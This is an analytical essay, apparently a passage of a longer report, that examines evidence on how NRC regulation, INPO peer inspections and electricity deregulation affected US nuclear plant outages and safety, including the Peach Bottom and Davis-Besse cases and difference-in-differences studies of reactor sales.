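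*Nuclear power plant performance* (Krautmann and Solow, 1992) provides some independent evidence that learning had slowed. After Three Mile Island, boiling water reactors seemed to perform worse as they aged, and pressurized water reactors, the other main American type, showed little of their earlier improvement with age. This is consistent with the fall in outage risk, because many unplanned outages last less than a day and can become much rarer without greatly increasing a plant's output.

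But Krautmann and Solow also concluded that the hoped-for gains in reliability would not come, yet Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* reports that reactor performance reached record levels in 1992. Learning curves were a poor guide to what plants could achieve, which weakens the case for using them to estimate what would have happened without the reforms.

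The reforms may also have caused some of the outages in the middle period, because plants were installing new equipment and changing procedures in the early 1980s. If so, part of the later improvement came from finishing that work.

### The plants that started with the most outages

David and colleagues also found that 12 of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. They reason that the NRC and INPO would have concentrated on the worst plants, whose owners also had the most reason to fear a forced shutdown.

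The pattern is much weaker in percentages. These averages come from the study's estimates for individual plants, where 1.00 is the average risk in 1976–1979:

| Initial risk | Plants | 1976–79 | 1986–91 | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 14 | 1.61 | 0.69 | −0.92 | −57% |
| Middle | 17 | 1.11 | 0.62 | −0.49 | −44% |
| Lowest | 15 | 0.61 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −38% |

The top group is missing Browns Ferry 1, which had the fourth-highest initial risk but did not operate at all in 1986–1991.

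Regression to the mean could produce the remaining difference. David and colleagues call that explanation "highly implausible" because the plants with the lowest initial risk stayed stable, when regression should have made them worse. But the average risk was halving at the time, so a plant that stayed at 0.40 would have gone from 40 percent of the average to 78 percent. In an industry that is improving overall, the best plants can regress toward the average without getting worse, because the others catch up.

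Some of the best plants did get worse. Estimated risk rose at only three plants, and all three were among the six with the lowest initial risk:

| Plant | 1976–79 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Oyster Creek | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Nine Mile Point 1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

If the three increases had been scattered at random among the 46 plants with data for both periods, the chance that all three would fall in the lowest six was about 1 in 760. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because estimates for low-risk plants rest on fewer outages and are more likely to rise by chance. The increases are also small and uncertain. The interval for Three Mile Island 1 was 0.11–0.59 in the first period and 0.22–0.63 in the last.

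The differences in risk between plants are a further reason for doubt. They should have narrowed in proportional terms if regulators had brought the worst plants closer to the rest, but they did not. The highest risk was 8.5 times the lowest in 1976–1979 and 9 times in 1986–1991. The standard deviation of the logarithms of the estimates, which measures proportional spread across all the plants, was about 0.48 in both periods. The later estimates are noisier, so the true spread may have narrowed slightly, but most of the change looks like a general decline in risk, with some plants changing rank.

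Random error alone probably can't explain the reshuffling. Palisades had the highest estimated initial risk, at 2.13 (interval 1.62–2.79), so it really was much worse than average. But regression to the mean can also occur when problems are real but temporary, such as a batch of faulty parts. Age may also have mattered. Eight of the ten plants with the highest initial risk had opened in 1973 or later, compared with three of the ten with the lowest. The model adjusts only for a plant's first year, so it may miss later improvement as operators at newer plants gained experience.

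Regression to the mean does not explain why the average risk halved, because the sample included both good and bad plants. It mainly undermines the claim that the pattern across plants shows the effect of regulatory pressure.

### How hard the NRC pressed

The study had no data on how many inspections, fines or warnings each plant received, so the idea that regulators put the most pressure on the worst plants is an assumption.

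Some evidence from the period, however, suggests that bad performance did not always bring strict enforcement. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." It also cites a 1993 inspector general's report in which NRC inspectors said their superiors or others had discouraged them from finding violations. POGO was making a case against the NRC, and a few complaints can't show how the agency treated plants in general.

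Counting violations would not measure the pressure reliably either. Like pilots' incident reports, the count depends partly on how much goes unrecorded, so a plant with many recorded violations may be badly run or may have an unusually thorough inspector. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) addressed this problem by modeling data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections, allowing for violations that went undetected or persisted from one inspection to the next. He used the models to compare inspectors' detection rates and to examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants. A later congressional study found that recorded violations varied dramatically between regions, which Claims Journal's *Uneven Enforcement Suspected at Nuclear Plants* presented as a sign of inconsistent enforcement.

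A stronger test of the NRC's influence would follow individual plants after changes in inspection or enforcement unrelated to their recent performance, such as the arrival of a stricter inspector. Plants that the NRC singled out for poor results would be a weaker test, because they would tend to improve anyway through regression to the mean.

### Events that came close to core damage

The NRC has also tried to measure the danger more directly. For each serious event, its analysts calculate the probability, given the failures that occurred, that others would have followed and caused core damage. If equipment was out of service but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the outage raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls an event a precursor if either figure is at least about 1 in a million, and a significant precursor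 if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors since 1969, not counting the Three Mile Island accident itself:

| Period | Significant precursors | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–75 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1976–79 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 1980–85 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1986–91 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1992–2023 | 3 | 0.1 |

Significant precursors became much rarer even as the number of reactors grew in the 1980s, and the most recent was in 2002. Their number also fell earlier than outage risk did. Between 1976–1979 and 1980–1985, the annual average fell by about 70 percent, while outage risk fell by only 20 percent. The reforms may have first made shutdowns less likely to turn into something worse, and only later made them less common.

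In one early event, in September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened repeatedly and then stuck open. The same kind of failure contributed to the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later. Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 57 events, including the one in 2002, when inspectors found cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor's lid. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an NRC task force made 49 recommendations after that discovery, and 46 of them were about enforcing existing rules better. So the NRC could have good rules without getting their full benefit.

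The long-term trend in precursors is uncertain because the NRC has repeatedly changed how it selects and analyzes events. The agency says its simpler early calculations may have overstated some risks, while its early screening probably missed some less serious events. Sattison concludes that these changes make the program's reports unsuitable for inferring overall risk trends.

A comparison over a shorter period avoids part of this problem, because analysts used the same process for 1969–1979 and 1980–1981. Sattison reports that their estimate of the frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. That 14-fold drop is too sudden to credit mainly to reforms that took years to complete. A few extreme events probably inflated the earlier figure. The NRC currently lists the probability of core damage as 40 percent for the 1975 Browns Ferry fire, 30 percent for a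 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, and no more than 3 percent for any other event.

Accident precursors have been rare recently but are no longer clearly declining. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 10 in 2024 and 74 in 2015–2024, the lowest ten-year total on record, with no significant trend within the decade. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the combined risk. Failures of emergency diesel generators contributed to 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992. The NRC's report to Congress on abnormal occurrences covers significant precursors, and no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria.

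The NRC takes the lack of an upward trend as a sign that its oversight and the plants' own risk management remain effective. That is possible, but the trend would also be flat if oversight had little effect and nothing else was changing.

### Why the NRC and INPO are hard to separate

Every utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, while the NRC's reforms were still under way. Both organizations promoted training, inspected plants and explicitly aimed to reduce scrams. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes their parallel programs for sharing lessons from operating problems. No American plant was subject to only one of them, so the study has no comparison group for either organization.

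Plant owners deserve some of the credit too. In ten of the 11 groups of neighboring reactors with the same owner, the reactors did not differ significantly in outage risk or in how that risk changed. Most of these neighbors also shared a design, but reactors of similar design under different owners often had very different results. David and colleagues suggest that management is part of the reason. Good managers may have needed little outside pressure, while weaker ones may have improved only because the NRC or INPO pushed them.

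The estimated 49 percent reduction therefore combines the effects of the NRC, INPO, the owners' own efforts and any remaining learning. Separating the NRC's effect from INPO's would require records of what each did at each plant and when. Those records would help only if the two sometimes acted at different times or on different plants.

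## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Outage figures cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. The way INPO's inspections work gives some indication of what it could have achieved, but cases in which INPO and the NRC acted at different times are a better guide.

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO spends about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. About 375 people work there, including some whom utilities lend for 18 to 24 months. Its inspections follow a regular cycle:

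1. Plants send INPO data all year on equipment, power output and minor events. INPO's analysts look for early signs of decline.
2. About every two years, a team visits. Full peer reviews, with 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with smaller visits. Staff from other utilities join the teams.
3. The visitors watch people work, put operating crews through simulated emergencies and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the NRC's rules.
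4. The team rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and presents the results to the utility's chief executive.
5. The utility has to correct the weaknesses, and INPO checks that it has. Weak plants get more attention and more help.

If a utility doesn't respond, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend the utility's membership. INPO cannot fine or close a plant.

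Much of the pressure comes from other utilities. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* reported in 2010 that chief executives had to attend a meeting about INPO's plant evaluations, where those with poor results answered to their peers. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power. He said he always knew how his company's nuclear plant was doing but knew less about its coal plants.

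INPO also runs the system that accredits plants' training programs. Jeff Place of INPO told the American Nuclear Society that a five-member panel, with three members from outside the utilities, decides every six years whether to renew each accreditation. Accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation, because the agency relies on it to enforce its training rule and reviews the process every year.

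INPO also circulates lessons from one plant to the rest. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 shows why that matters. According to Devanney, a blogger who wants insurers to take over certifying plants, a shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that INPO, unlike the NRC, circulates solutions and good practices as well as problems.

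Finally, INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' collective insurer, and poor ratings can increase what members pay.

### Why utilities would police one another

The best-known account of INPO is *Hostages of each other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the idea that an accident at one plant endangers every utility with a reactor, because the public and politicians will turn against all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

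American law also links reactor owners financially, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of compensating the public after a serious accident. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, describe how this worked in the 1980s. Private insurance covered the first $160 million of damage. Every reactor's owner then owed up to $5 million, which came to about $500 million for 100 reactors. The owner of the wrecked reactor paid no more into this pool than anyone else, and the industry owed nothing above the combined limit.

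Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and believes it drove the utilities to create INPO. But the sums involved were small. Dubin and Rothwell assumed a 0.03 percent chance of an accident per reactor per year, or about 3 percent a year for 100 reactors. The expected annual charge was then:

0.03 × $5 million = $150,000 per reactor

If INPO had cut every plant's risk by a tenth, each reactor's owner would have saved about $15,000 a year in expected charges, and the whole industry about $1.5 million. That is far less than INPO costs today, even allowing for inflation.

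The shared charge gave owners even less reason to improve their own plants. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long a utility would wait before installing a safety system that reduced its accident risk by a tenth:

| Maximum charge per reactor | Same charge for all | Charge 30% lower with the system |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.8 years | About 3.6 years |
| $65 million | 3.6 years | 1.65 years |

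In a model of a profit-maximizing utility, making the charge 13 times as large barely changed the delay when every utility paid the same, because most of the risk of having to pay came from other utilities' reactors. Linking a large charge to the plant's own safety cut the delay by more than half. These results are not observations of what utilities did.

Other losses were much larger. Dubin and Rothwell report that cleaning up Three Mile Island's damaged reactor would cost an estimated $1 billion, and the plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, did not restart until October 1985. After Fukushima, plans for new American reactors stalled, although the accident was in Japan. The hostage theory is therefore plausible, even though Price-Anderson explains little of it.

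The theory explains why a utility would want strict inspections at other plants, but not why it would accept them at its own. A careless owner would do best if everyone else were careful. INPO needs a way to make such an owner cooperate, and Peach Bottom was a test of whether it had one.

### The warnings at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran in the 1980s. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a history of its failures, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC on the company's behalf. It is a rare public record of INPO's private dealings with a member:

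| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the company's top two executives about supervision, accountability and "culture" |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 |
| January 1986 | Pate writes that standards are "unacceptably low"; managers respond defensively |
| June 1986 | An NRC assessment also criticizes management, and a senior NRC official writes to the chief executive |
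| October 1986 | INPO raises the rating slightly, to 4 |
| November 1986 | The NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 31, 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
| August 1987 | INPO tells a committee of the board that the company's basic approach has not changed |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the rating to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate tells the board that nobody at headquarters appears to have been held accountable |

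The company did respond to the warnings. Austin says it started an improvement program in 1985, a more comprehensive one in 1986 and a management reorganization at the end of that year. It also hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. When the engineers saw how the operators behaved, they reported it to the company's managers, without success, and then to the NRC.

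People the company later interviewed described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights in the control room. One witness reported an occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but it had not discovered this behavior, and it had raised the plant's rating five months before the shutdown.

INPO also depended on the company for information. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the interviews, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. The insurance link didn't prevent the crisis either, even though the company had directed INPO in November 1984 to give the insurer, NEIL, a copy of each evaluation report.

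Much more changed after the NRC's order. By January 1988 the company had formed and retrained new shift teams, replaced the plant's manager and hired 29 people from outside. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, told Congress that the company needed substantial changes at all levels before the plant could restart. James Everett, still chief executive, signed Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) in February. An NRC transcript shows that Joseph Paquette was chief executive by the time the company briefed the commissioners on restarting.

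The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's cost at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. Almost all of that cost therefore came from the shutdown, which INPO could not have imposed.

This is good evidence that INPO's private pressure could fail for more than two years. It is weaker evidence that government inspectors were better, because the NRC's criticism in 1986 had also failed and only the power to close the plant worked.

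INPO's diagnosis still seems to have mattered. INPO had already told the board that the problems began at headquarters when the company told the NRC in September 1987 that they were mainly at the plant. The NRC rejected the company's account, and its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) faulted corporate as well as plant management. The NRC may have reached that view on its own, but INPO's letter gave the directors an expert opinion that their own executives disputed.

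Peach Bottom is also unrepresentative, because when a private warning persuades a utility to fix its plant, there is no shutdown and no public letter. INPO may have had many such successes, but this case cannot show how many.

### A hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water. The corrosion had developed over years without the owner, the NRC or INPO recognizing it. No one had inspected the lid properly, despite clues such as rust in the air filters.

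INPO saw serious trouble at Peach Bottom but could not make the company act. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had the power to close the plant but took no action against the corrosion because it did not know about it.

The case also shows why a second inspector may help less than expected. Suppose each inspector misses one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one problem in 25. If they rely on the same information and make the same assumptions, the second could miss every problem the first missed.

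INPO responded partly by paying more attention to attitudes. It published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), and its teams now review safety culture at every evaluation. Both steps address the habit of explaining away warning signs, but the absence of another such hole doesn't show whether the reviews work.

### The MIT model

Press coverage sometimes cites a calculation of INPO's effect. Camacho refers to 1998 MIT research that "modeled the effects of INPO" and showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The source is almost certainly Humera Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information flows between INPO and the industry, then linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility.

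That utility model probably came from earlier theses under the same supervisor. *System Dynamics Analysis of Financial Factors in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Turek, 1995) describes a utility model with sections for the plant, finances, politics and information. Its equations show how quantities such as equipment defects and repair work affect each other, and they include learning curves for the plant's staff.

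Such a model can show how INPO might improve a plant, but the size of the improvement depends on the modeler's assumptions. Suppose a plant eliminates 10 percent of its remaining causes of shutdowns each year through its own experience and another 5 percent by learning from INPO. After ten years, 0.85¹⁰, or 20 percent, of the original causes remain. Without INPO, 0.90¹⁰, or 35 percent, would remain. In this model, INPO reduces shutdowns by 44 percent. If its assumed contribution were 1 percent a year instead of 5, the reduction would be 11 percent.

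Fitting the model to real data would not solve this problem. A plant that learned 15 percent a year entirely by itself would produce the same record as one that learned 10 percent by itself and 5 percent from INPO. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need plants that had different amounts of contact with INPO for reasons unrelated to their performance.

In the abstract, Khan describes the thesis as a "depiction of the learning effect" and mentions no comparison of that kind. It is best read as assuming that plants learn from INPO and exploring the consequences, not as estimating how much they learned.

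### What the ratings could show

INPO says that the number of plants with low ratings has fallen substantially. Place adds that the industry has beaten its target every year in a ten-year effort to halve "consequential events," which INPO regards as precursors to more serious ones. These figures may reflect real progress, but INPO sets the standards and assigns the ratings, and neither figure has a comparison group.

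INPO also credits its special reports with reversing bad trends. After engineering problems increased in 2014, for example, it issued recommendations to every plant, and says that performance immediately began to improve. Because INPO issues these reports when results are unusually bad, regression to the mean would often produce an improvement even if the reports had no effect.

Matching each plant's ratings with its later shutdowns would be a better use of the data. If low ratings predicted trouble that public records did not, INPO's inspectors would deserve credit for detecting it, but this would not show that they prevented any trouble.

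Measuring whether INPO's help works is harder because the weakest plants get the most of it, so a simple comparison could make good advice look harmful. One alternative is to use differences in timing. INPO introduced continuous monitoring at American plants in 2014 but did not extend it to the foreign plants under its supervision until 2019. Comparing how the two groups changed between those years could give an estimate of that program's effect, though not of INPO's effect as a whole.

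Outsiders cannot easily do any of this, because INPO and its members keep plants' ratings and reports confidential. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. The court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish, according to ELR's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

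INPO has a reasonable argument for secrecy, since its reports rely on candid comments from plant workers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the industry's claim that the inspections work. INPO could make some checking possible by giving independent researchers old ratings with the plants' names removed, although plants with distinctive histories would be easy to recognize.

### Main cause, junior partner or public relations

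Devanney gives INPO most of the credit. He argues that the plants would not deteriorate if the NRC disappeared, because INPO's inspectors are experienced operators who know where to look. But even he attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. He also thinks INPO has become bloated and that the big utilities control it. A reader of his blog who had been through inspections by both organizations recalled that plants "would bend over backwards to please INPO" but fight the NRC.

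Peach Bottom fits better with the view that INPO's advice carries weight because the NRC may order a shutdown if a utility ignores it, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that INPO could do without the NRC. In Camacho's article, former NRC official Scott Morris calls the two organizations complementary. If they are, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed separately, just as with a warning device and the rule that requires it.

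A more suspicious view is that INPO mainly protects the industry's reputation. Utility executives sit on its board, and it keeps bad news private. Marvin Fertel, then head of the industry's policy organization, praised INPO in Claims Journal for helping stop any one company from damaging the whole industry.

Protecting the industry's reputation and preventing accidents usually require the same work, though. The two goals conflict when a plant has a dangerous problem that the public doesn't know about. INPO's policy is to make sure the NRC learns of any violation that a utility fails to report, and Pate asked Philadelphia Electric to share his harsh letter with the NRC. But he asked nine months after the shutdown, when the scandal was already public, so the letter is weak evidence of what INPO would do about a problem that was still secret.

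### Fewer government inspections and reluctant newcomers

Whether INPO can work without a strong regulator became a practical question in 2026. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans to reduce the agency's own plant inspections. In September, the NRC also proposed overhauling its licensing and oversight rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

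Cutting NRC inspections would do little harm if the NRC's inspectors mostly found problems that INPO's would find anyway. In the earlier example, removing one of the two inspectors would raise the share of missed problems from one in 25 to one in five if they worked independently, but would change nothing if they always caught the same problems. The NRC already uses operating data that INPO collects, so the two are not fully independent. A less visible harm is that INPO may lose influence if utilities become less afraid of the NRC.

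Some new reactor companies are hesitating to join INPO. In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot program for advanced reactors that belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Place said INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven other companies and was in early talks with five more.

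The hostage theory helps explain both sides. A utility with a dozen reactors could lose a great deal from a startup's accident, so it wants the startup to join INPO. The startup has no operating fleet to lose and little money for dues and inspections. It also benefits from the public trust that INPO's members have built, whether or not it joins. Insurers could change the startup's incentives, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

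### Comparing members with non-members

If some of these companies start reactors without joining INPO, researchers will have a group of American operators outside it for the first time since 1980. There could soon be enough shutdowns to compare the two groups. If non-members averaged one unplanned shutdown per reactor per year and members averaged half that, a study would need about 47 reactor-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ten reactors in each group would provide that much data in about five years.

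The reactors themselves would cause more difficulty. Established members run large water-cooled plants, while many newcomers plan small reactors with other coolants. A simple design might shut down less often even when run carelessly, and an unfamiliar one might shut down more often even when run very well. A shutdown could also mean something different at a very small reactor, which contains much less radioactive material. The companies that choose to join may also be more cautious to begin with.

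Researchers could not make a difference-in-differences comparison at first, because new reactors have no record from before their owners chose whether to join. The best substitute would be to compare reactors of the same design and age, some owned by members and others by non-members. If there are too few of those, researchers could compare only the turbines, pumps and other equipment outside the reactor, which Place says are often very similar across designs. If a company joined several years after starting up, researchers could also compare its results before and after joining, provided that it didn't join because of a run of bad results.

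## Electricity deregulation, mergers and plant closures

Because every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, researchers had no non-members to compare with members. Electricity deregulation, however, split the industry into two groups, and economists could compare how each changed. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices, while most of the rest stayed under price regulation.

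### Why market prices reward shorter outages

Under traditional regulation, a state commission sets a utility's prices high enough to cover its costs and give it a return on its investments. If a reactor breaks down, the utility runs more expensive plants instead, and its customers pay the difference. Davis and Wolfram (2011) explain in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that commissions could refuse to pass on these costs but rarely did, because they had trouble telling bad luck from bad management and did not want to seem to be putting safety at risk.

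A company that sells at market prices bears the loss itself. Davis and Wolfram assume a price of $60 per megawatt-hour and a fuel cost of $7. Most other costs, such as wages, continue during a shutdown, so each day of outage costs the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor about:

1,000 × 24 × ($60 − $7) ≈ $1.3 million

Shortening a refueling outage by two weeks would be worth about $18 million.

The same incentive could endanger safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) notes that some policymakers expected the new owners to ignore safety. Suppose a $5 million inspection would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. The inspection prevents $10 million in expected losses, so it is worth doing. But the law limits an owner's liability. If the owner would lose only $5 billion in the accident, the inspection prevents only $500,000 of its own expected losses,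 and it saves money by skipping it. A price-regulated utility has less reason to skip the inspection, because its customers pay for it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) looked for precedents in American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power. It concluded that deregulation "need not be incompatible with a reasonable safety record," but found harmful effects in all three industries. The most notable involved financial pressure, problems with safety culture after mergers, greater use of contractors, and staff cuts.

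### Who bought the reactors

Boston Edison made the first sale in July 1999, selling its Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to Entergy. Utilities had sold 36 reactors by November 2002 and sold another 12 in 2004–2007, for a total of 48 out of 103. Some of these sales were transfers within a corporate group. In August 2000, for example, Public Service Electric and Gas moved three New Jersey reactors to its affiliate PSEG Power. The same people could keep running a plant after such a transfer, but an outage now cost their company money.

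Ownership also became more concentrated. In the mid-1990s, the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors. By the end of 2009 it ran more than six, and Entergy, Exelon and NextEra together operated about a third of US nuclear capacity. In January 2001, Exelon took over 14 reactors from Commonwealth Edison and Philadelphia Electric, including the two at Peach Bottom. Regulated utilities merged too, as in the 1997 deal that created FirstEnergy.

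### The effect on output

The published version of the study, Davis and Wolfram (2012), associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent gain in operating performance, mainly from shorter outages. The 2011 draft sets out the estimates in detail. It uses each reactor's monthly output from 1970 to 2009, as a percentage of the capacity in its original design. In simplified form, the difference-in-differences regression is:

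output = reactor's own baseline + month effect + age effect + b × sold

Here "sold" is 0 until the sale and 1 from then on. The month effect removes anything that changed for all reactors at once, so b is the extra improvement at the sold ones. The intervals below follow from the draft's standard errors:

| Comparison | Gain in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sold and unsold reactors, ignoring their earlier records | 6.5 | 4.1–8.9 |
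| Each reactor against its own baseline (main estimate) | 10.2 | 6.3–14.1 |
| Same, without the years 1996–1998 | 8.8 | 4.9–12.7 |
| Same, without reactors that had year-long outages in 1996–1998 | 8.2 | 4.5–11.9 |
| Same, adjusting for year-long outages and the three years after them | 7.4 | 4.5–10.3 |

The first estimate is smaller than the second because the sold reactors had been running worse than the others for years, so a simple comparison understates how much they improved.

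The last three rows address possible regression to the mean. Ten reactors had outages of a year or more in 1996–1998, a period when NRC inspectors were finding dozens of problems, and utilities later sold seven of the ten. Those reactors would probably have recovered under any owner. Davis and Wolfram keep the long outages in their main estimate because market prices give owners a strong reason to avoid them. But including them also credits the sales with some of that recovery, so a gain of 7 to 9 points is a safer estimate.

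Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the whole gain. It could have brought the sold reactors up to the level of the others, but they ran better than the others in every year from 2003 to 2009. Buyers also had little chance to pick the most promising reactors, because in every state except Michigan, utilities sold either all of the state's reactors or none. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that a reactor's reliability up to 1996 did not help predict whether its owner would sell it.

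Other researchers have found similar gains. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, reproduced the result with more years of data. Benson estimated that separating privately owned North American reactors from the regulated power grid business raised their availability by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points. His preliminary results from another method were smaller, possibly zero, but he had little confidence in the coding behind them.

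Davis and Wolfram used daily records from 1999 to 2009 to find out where the extra output came from. Sold reactors gained 3.8 points from operating on more days, about 1.7 from higher maximum output and 0.4 from running closer to full power. The total is about 6 points, not 10, mainly because the daily records leave out most of the sold reactors' poor earlier years.

The 3.8 points equal about 14 more days of operation a year. The average outage, normally about 21 days, became 6 days shorter, while the number of outages fell from about 1.7 a year to 1.6. Shorter outages therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the days saved and about half of the total gain in output. This split is uncertain because neither change is statistically significant by itself. But the gains were largest in May and November, when many reactors refuel, which also suggests that owners saved time mainly on refueling.

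### Separating deregulation from mergers

A company with many reactors can employ its own refueling specialists, while a utility with one reactor may depend on contractors because it refuels only every 18 months. A company with many reactors can also share good ideas among its plants. FirstEnergy's plants, for example, discussed potential problems in a conference call at 7:30 every morning.

Mergers also enlarged the fleets of some utilities that kept their reactors, so Davis and Wolfram could estimate the effects of sales and consolidation separately. When they controlled for the number of other reactors each company operated, the estimated effect of a sale fell from 10.2 points to 7.8. Each additional reactor was associated with an increase of 0.48 points, though this was not statistically significant. On these figures, consolidation explains 2.4 points, or about a quarter, of the gain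 from a sale.

Consolidation may have mattered more than that. Among reactors that utilities never sold, each additional reactor in the fleet was associated with a statistically significant gain of 0.87 points. The regression results imply that a sale came with about five more reactors in the operator's fleet (2.4 ÷ 0.48). At 0.87 points per reactor, consolidation would explain about 4.4 points, more than 40 percent of the gain.

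The two causes also depended on each other, because companies built the largest fleets by buying reactors that states had opened to competition. In 2005, Exelon told New Jersey regulators that a contract to run another company's reactors did not give it enough financial incentive or control to bring them up to the standard of its own. If that is right, a large fleet operator's skills were most useful when it could keep the profits.

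### Whether safety suffered

The new owners did cut staff. At six sold plants with available figures, average employment fell by 18 percent between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 plants that utilities still owned. Six plants are a small sample, and fewer workers do not necessarily mean worse maintenance, but critics had feared cuts like these.

Hausman looked for harm by comparing the safety records of sold and unsold reactors, using difference-in-differences. She reports that sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious NRC enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. She concludes that safety improved but cautions that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare.

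Such estimates can be noisy. Davis and Wolfram estimate that scrams fell by 30 percent at sold reactors relative to the others, but the statistics they report imply a 95 percent interval from a 65 percent decrease to a 5 percent increase.

Some of these measures could improve even if plants were no more careful. Fewer outages of any kind mean fewer risky restarts, which should reduce scrams. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during outages, so shorter ones should reduce their exposure. Enforcement actions depend partly on what inspectors look for. A decline in fires is harder to explain without greater care, but fires are uncommon.

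Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms.

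A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that deregulation improved safety. Utilities had made three-quarters of the sales by late 2002, so a response to the new incentives should have been visible before 2008, unless it took many years to develop. Still, with a margin of error as wide as Davis and Wolfram's, even an estimated 30 percent reduction would not be statistically significant. Lei and Tsai's criticism also applies only to emergency shutdowns, not to fires or radiation exposure.

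There is therefore fairly good evidence that routine safety problems did not increase greatly, but only weak evidence that safety improved. None of this evidence shows what happened to the risk of a catastrophe, which Hausman notes cannot be measured directly. She also expects competition to be compatible with safety only where a strong regulator can close unsafe plants. An owner about to close a plant anyway might skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

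### How much of the improvement the sales explain

Both the sold and unsold reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so the existence of these bodies cannot explain why the sold reactors improved more. The two bodies could still have had a large effect, because the comparison doesn't measure benefits that both groups received equally.

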